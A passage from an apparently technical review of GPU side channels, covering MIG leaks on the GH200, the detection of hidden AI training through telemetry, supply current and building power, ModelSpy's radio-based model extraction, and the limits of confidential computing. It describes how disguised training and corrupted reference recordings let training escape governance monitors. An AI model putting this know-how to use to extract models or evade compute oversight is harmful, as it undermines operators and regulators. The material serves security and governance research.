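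The test used one model, Gemma 3 1B, handling one request at a time. The attacker looked for the pattern that appeared when the victim's GPU program shut down, and calculated the answer's length from how long the program had been running. A normal server doesn't shut down after each answer, so the attacker would need another way to tell when an answer ended.

The model also wrote only about three tokens a second (128 tokens in about 39 seconds), much slower than a model of this size normally runs on such a powerful GPU. At that speed, an error of 4.6 tokens is about a second and a half. If the model wrote 50 tokens a second and the attacker's timing was no more precise, the error would be nearly 80 tokens. The method in *Behind Bars* seems more useful for measuring answers because it follows activity as the model writes.

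### Whether the GH200 leaks are a security issue

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it didn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its family of chip-to-chip connections, which includes the one between the GH200's CPU and GPU.

In the results so far, the attacker learns which public model is running, or roughly how much text it has processed, but not the text or the weights. The reviewers who accepted the paper said that recovering a language model's input or output would have made the paper stronger.

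But the leak may sometimes be more precise. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say that an attacker whose memory happened to share a counter with the victim's could estimate, to within 5%, how often the victim had used that region. They leave attacks based on this to future work. Even a coarse leak matters to a customer who chose MIG because NVIDIA advertises it as isolation.

On NVLink, the researchers reply that their attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share a physical connection. They are right that it doesn't depend on congestion there, since one leak comes from the counters and the other from delays in the driver before the data starts to move. They add that tenants on a machine with several GH200s could affect each other through the driver without sharing a connection, but they don't report testing this.

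However, NVIDIA may have meant that untrusted tenants never share the connection between a GH200's CPU and GPU. All the MIG instances on a GH200 use that connection, so these tenants would never share a GH200, and the attack as tested would have no victim. The researchers' reply doesn't answer this argument. They say that clouds often share such machines, but they don't name a provider that rents parts of a GH200 to strangers, and they ran their experiments on machines they had to themselves.

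The researchers are right that MIG's isolation is incomplete on the GH200, and NVIDIA may be right that few customers are exposed. But NVIDIA's response offers little reassurance to an operator who does use MIG to separate strangers on that chip, because NVIDIA seems to assume that nobody does this. The response is also somewhat at odds with NVIDIA's advice to Kim and colleagues, which recommended features such as MIG for keeping untrusted programs apart.

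### Separate drivers and newer chips

NVIDIA could fix the counter leak in future hardware by giving each MIG instance its own counters. The driver leak is harder to remove. On some machines, an operator can combine MIG with virtual GPUs to give each tenant its own driver as well as its own part of the chip, but NVIDIA doesn't yet support this on Arm-based machines such as the GH200.

Separate drivers might not be enough, because all the tenants still share the software that manages the virtual GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suspect that the delays could move to that software. They also cite MIGraine, an attack that detects other tenants' page faults (requests for data that isn't yet in the right memory) across MIG instances, even when each tenant has a separate virtual GPU.

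NVIDIA also plans to combine MIG with confidential computing, which protects a tenant's program and data from the machine's operator. NVIDIA lists cache side channels among the attacks its confidential-computing design mitigates. *Behind Bars* couldn't test whether memory barriers would still leak with this combination because the driver wasn't available at the time.

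## Observers who need no process of their own on the machine

MIG and virtual GPUs protect tenants from one another, and restrictions on counters protect a user from other ordinary users. Neither protects against the operator, who administers the machine and can read telemetry for the whole machine, or against someone who places a sensor near the hardware. These observers need administrative or physical access instead of a program on the victim's chip.

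Much of the recent research on what observers without a process on the machine can learn comes from AI governance, where the observer is a regulator or cloud provider who wants to know whether someone is training a large model. The person using the GPU may want to hide it. These observers use the same signals as attackers.

### What one reading a second reveals

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect whether a GPU is training a model. It uses nine readings taken once a second from NVML, the NVIDIA library behind nvidia-smi: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Ordinary users can often see several of these too.

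The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop RTX 4050 to a data-centre B200. The GPUs were training models in 867 runs and running inference in 352. The other 185 runs included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling. A random forest classified 30-second windows of readings with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Results were almost as good with five-second windows.

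Rahman and Tajdari explain that training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an answer. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as just processing it. But a GPU can be equally busy with either, and 101 of the 286 inference set-ups they tried on an H100 did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. The classifier therefore also needs patterns over time, such as a regular rise and fall in power.

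The false-alarm rate would matter more in practice than it did in the test, because training made up 62% of the runs. If only 1% of a provider's windows contained training, the formula for open-world precision gives

0.989 / (0.989 + 99 × 0.0306) ≈ 25%

so three out of four flagged windows would be false alarms. A provider could wait for several flagged windows in a row. That would help with scattered errors, but a customer whose legitimate work resembles training would keep setting off the alarm.

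The 98.2% also comes from a test in which the classifier had often seen other runs of the same workload. When Rahman and Tajdari left one ordinary workload at a time out of the training data, average accuracy on the missing workload was 97.6%. Unfamiliar hardware made even less difference when the training data was varied. A classifier trained on eight types of GPU was right at least 99.4% of the time on the ninth, probably because it had already seen most of the same workloads on the other eight. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. An operator who can train on a mixed fleet is therefore much better prepared than an attacker who can train only on a consumer GPU.

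These experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server and didn't include inference for many users at once, which commercial model services do constantly.

### Readings that the observed party controls

A regulator can't assume that a GPU's readings are genuine, as an attacker spying on a colleague usually can. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever administers the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its use. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. When the GPU's owner is being observed, their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings and signs them on the way to the regulator.

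They also consider a cloud customer who controls ordinary programs but not the operating system. This assumption fits a service that runs customers' containers. It fits less well when a customer rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU, because NVIDIA's driver then runs inside that virtual machine and the provider can't simply trust readings that pass through it.

Monfared and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use telemetry. A regulator sends the GPU a problem to solve and times the answer, and a late answer suggests that the GPU was busy with something else. The regulator is relying on contention, as a spy would, and again needs a program running on the GPU.

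### Measuring the supply current

A meter outside the computer avoids the problem of forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug that measured the whole computer. The two correlated at 0.895 across 13 ordinary workloads, so even a cheap household meter picks up much of the same signal.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a much faster instrument that senses changes in current from outside the cable. It recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200's auxiliary power supply at about 200,000 samples a second.

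In Kimpson's scheme, the operator declares what the GPU will be doing, which here was idling, reading prompts and generating text with a small language model. The verifier records the current during this work and fits a model to those recordings alone. Anything that later looks different raises an alarm. The verifier doesn't need a replica, because the recordings come from the GPU under observation. The agreement also forbids any undeclared work, which largely removes the open-world problem.

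The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure is weaker than it sounds. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 0.475, or less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm while the GPU was generating text, but if alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound after such a short test is

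−ln(0.05) / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour

The one alarm during idle time could also add up. At that rate, 1,000 idle GPUs would produce about 120 alarms an hour.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI.

Both studies included training that the operator had tried to disguise. Only Rahman and Tajdari adapted the disguises to the detector, and the detection rate for the hardest unfamiliar disguises fell to 43%.

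### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method depends on recordings of declared work, and different mistakes in those recordings have very different effects. If the verifier forgets to record the GPU idling, the monitor is in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. The monitor is then useless, but it is obvious that something is wrong.

The more worrying failures raise no alarm. The verifier uses one set of recordings to train the model on declared work and another to set the alarm threshold, the score that 5% of windows in the second set exceed. If the second set includes activity the model hasn't learned, those windows score high and raise the threshold. In one test, the model had learned only text generation, but the threshold recordings also included idling. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm on declared work.

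Nobody cheated in that example, but an operator who runs training during the recording can cause the same kind of failure. Kimpson advises making sure the operator can't train while the verifier records, and checking the monitor later with work the verifier knows to be training. The check has to resemble the cases the verifier worries about, because in one of the corrupted set-ups the monitor still flagged almost all openly run training but completely missed a harder case.

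Recordings from one day also match the same workload less well on other days. A reference taken from about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. The GPU and probe were the same throughout, so an attacker who trains on one card and measures another should expect at least as much mismatch.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on their own measurements of electrical current. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training, and the other labelled only 2.4% of them that way. The verifier could not have predicted from either classifier which result to expect.

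The results above come from one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers an observer who has only a power meter for the whole building. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall. This rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the method tracks it over five minutes instead of looking for a fixed frequency. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But these results come from simulations, and the researchers chose the amount of noise from inference. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also set off the detector.

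### An antenna in the next room

Attaching a coil to a power cable requires physical access to the server. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes ModelSpy, an attack that works from several metres away. A GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly give off radio waves, which get stronger or weaker as the GPU reads and writes its memory. The strength of the waves over time therefore follows the network's layers. The researchers picked up the signal with equipment that fit into a 20-litre backpack, an antenna and a software-controlled radio tuned to 5 GHz.

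*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes an earlier attack that used a cheap magnetic sensor. Xiao and colleagues say the sensor has to be within millimetres of the GPU's power cable.

ModelSpy is a model extraction attack that recovers the order of a network's layers, their types and settings such as filter size, but not the weights. The attacker prepares by running 2,560 networks on their own GPUs. For 2,300 of these, the attacker records memory activity with a profiler, which is easy to automate and label. Only the other 260 need radio recordings. The researchers tested the attack on 260 further networks not used in preparation. The attack requires the layer types to be known, and it has trouble with unusual ones.

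On five consumer cards (the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti), with the antenna one metre away, ModelSpy assigned 97.6% of the moments in the recording to the right type of layer. This measure gives long layers much more weight than short ones. ModelSpy made more mistakes in the sequence of layers, where the layer error rate, the measure that Cieslewicz used, averaged 14% and was 20% for ResNet-101.

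The researchers varied the conditions using the RTX 3060 Ti, except for the comparison between GPU generations, which covers all five cards.

| Conditions | Layer types | Layer settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One metre away, clear view | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
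| Prepared with PyTorch, victim uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Prepared with both, victim uses TensorFlow | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Prepared on one GPU generation, victim uses the other | 70.5% | 67.7% |

The attack weakens sharply with distance, and accuracy for layer types fell to 42.3% at seven metres. Walls made little difference. A mismatch in software libraries reduced accuracy more than moving the antenna from one metre to five, but the attacker can fix this by preparing with both libraries. The attacker must also know the victim's GPU generation, but could probably prepare for each popular one.

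To test whether the mistakes mattered, the researchers trained four reconstructed networks on a standard image task, and each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. This shows that the recovered designs work, but many designs would do about as well on a task this easy. The attacks with altered images are better evidence. On the same images, using the reconstructed designs instead of a mixture of common networks raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points.

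The test set-up is much more like a desktop computer in an office than a data centre. A server room may have hundreds of GPUs giving off similar signals, and large language models are usually spread over several of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to deal with this but leave it to future work. They also propose a defence in which the GPU runs dummy networks alongside the real one, which reduces speed somewhat. A server that handles several jobs at once might get some of this protection without dummy networks.

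Edge devices are more exposed because they sit in streets, shops and homes. Research described by North Carolina State University used electromagnetic recordings to recover the settings of every layer in neural networks running on a Google Edge TPU, a small chip designed to run them. The attack also worked on networks it had not been used on before.

### What confidential computing hides from the host

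Confidential computing is meant for customers who don't want to trust the operator. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that the processor keeps a program and its data in an area that the host's system software can't read. Before sending any secrets, the customer can use remote attestation, a cryptographic check that the expected code is running on genuine hardware with a known configuration. The paper cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations already used confidential computing in production.

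NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the H100. According to an article in ACM Queue, the host can still reach a small set of registers for managing the GPU but can't read the GPU's memory. NVIDIA also disables all performance counters while the protection is on, to prevent their use in side-channel attacks. A separate developer mode enables the counters again but switches off the security protections. The host sends the command that selects the mode, but the attestation report shows when developer mode is on, so a customer who checks it will notice.

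It is less clear how much ordinary telemetry remains available. Operators legitimately need to know their chips' temperature and power draw, and many servers provide these readings through a baseboard management controller, a small computer that runs independently of the main operating system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, assumes that the adversary has access through this controller. After *Energon*, NVIDIA advised disabling telemetry in such deployments, which suggests that some readings remain available until someone turns them off. This advice is reasonable for protecting customers from each other, but it can't protect them from the operator, who would be the one following it.

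Even if confidential computing hid all of a GPU's telemetry, an operator could still measure current with a coil on the power cable. Monfared and colleagues say that NVIDIA explicitly leaves advanced physical and side-channel attacks outside the design's scope. Encrypting data also does little to change when a GPU is busy or idle, so a detector like Kimpson's would probably still work once the verifier had recorded a new reference with confidential computing turned on. Confidential computing does make some older physical attacks harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* gives the example of attacks that reconstructed models by reading traffic on the memory and PCIe connections, which is now encrypted.

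### Monitoring dashboards open to outsiders

An outsider can sometimes see the same telemetry as the operator without running a process on the machine. Operators of large clusters usually collect GPU readings in one place and display them on a dashboard. Prometheus, a widely used open-source program that gathers and stores such readings, doesn't require a password by default. If an operator makes it reachable from the internet without adding one, anyone who finds the address can read the telemetry.

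On a Kubernetes cluster, monitoring tools often label each GPU's readings with the name of the container or job. These labels may reveal more than the readings, because they can show the model's name, as a process list can.

Without labels, the outsider would have to work from the readings, and dashboards often store only one every 15 or 30 seconds. At that rate, a 30-second window holds one or two readings instead of the 30 that Rahman and Tajdari used, which is too few to show a rhythm in the power draw. Slow changes in memory and power over hours or days would still be visible and might be enough to recognise a long training run. Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work.

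The size of this risk depends on how many dashboards are both open to outsiders and connected to GPUs. Counting all open dashboards would overstate it, because most servers monitored this way have no GPU.
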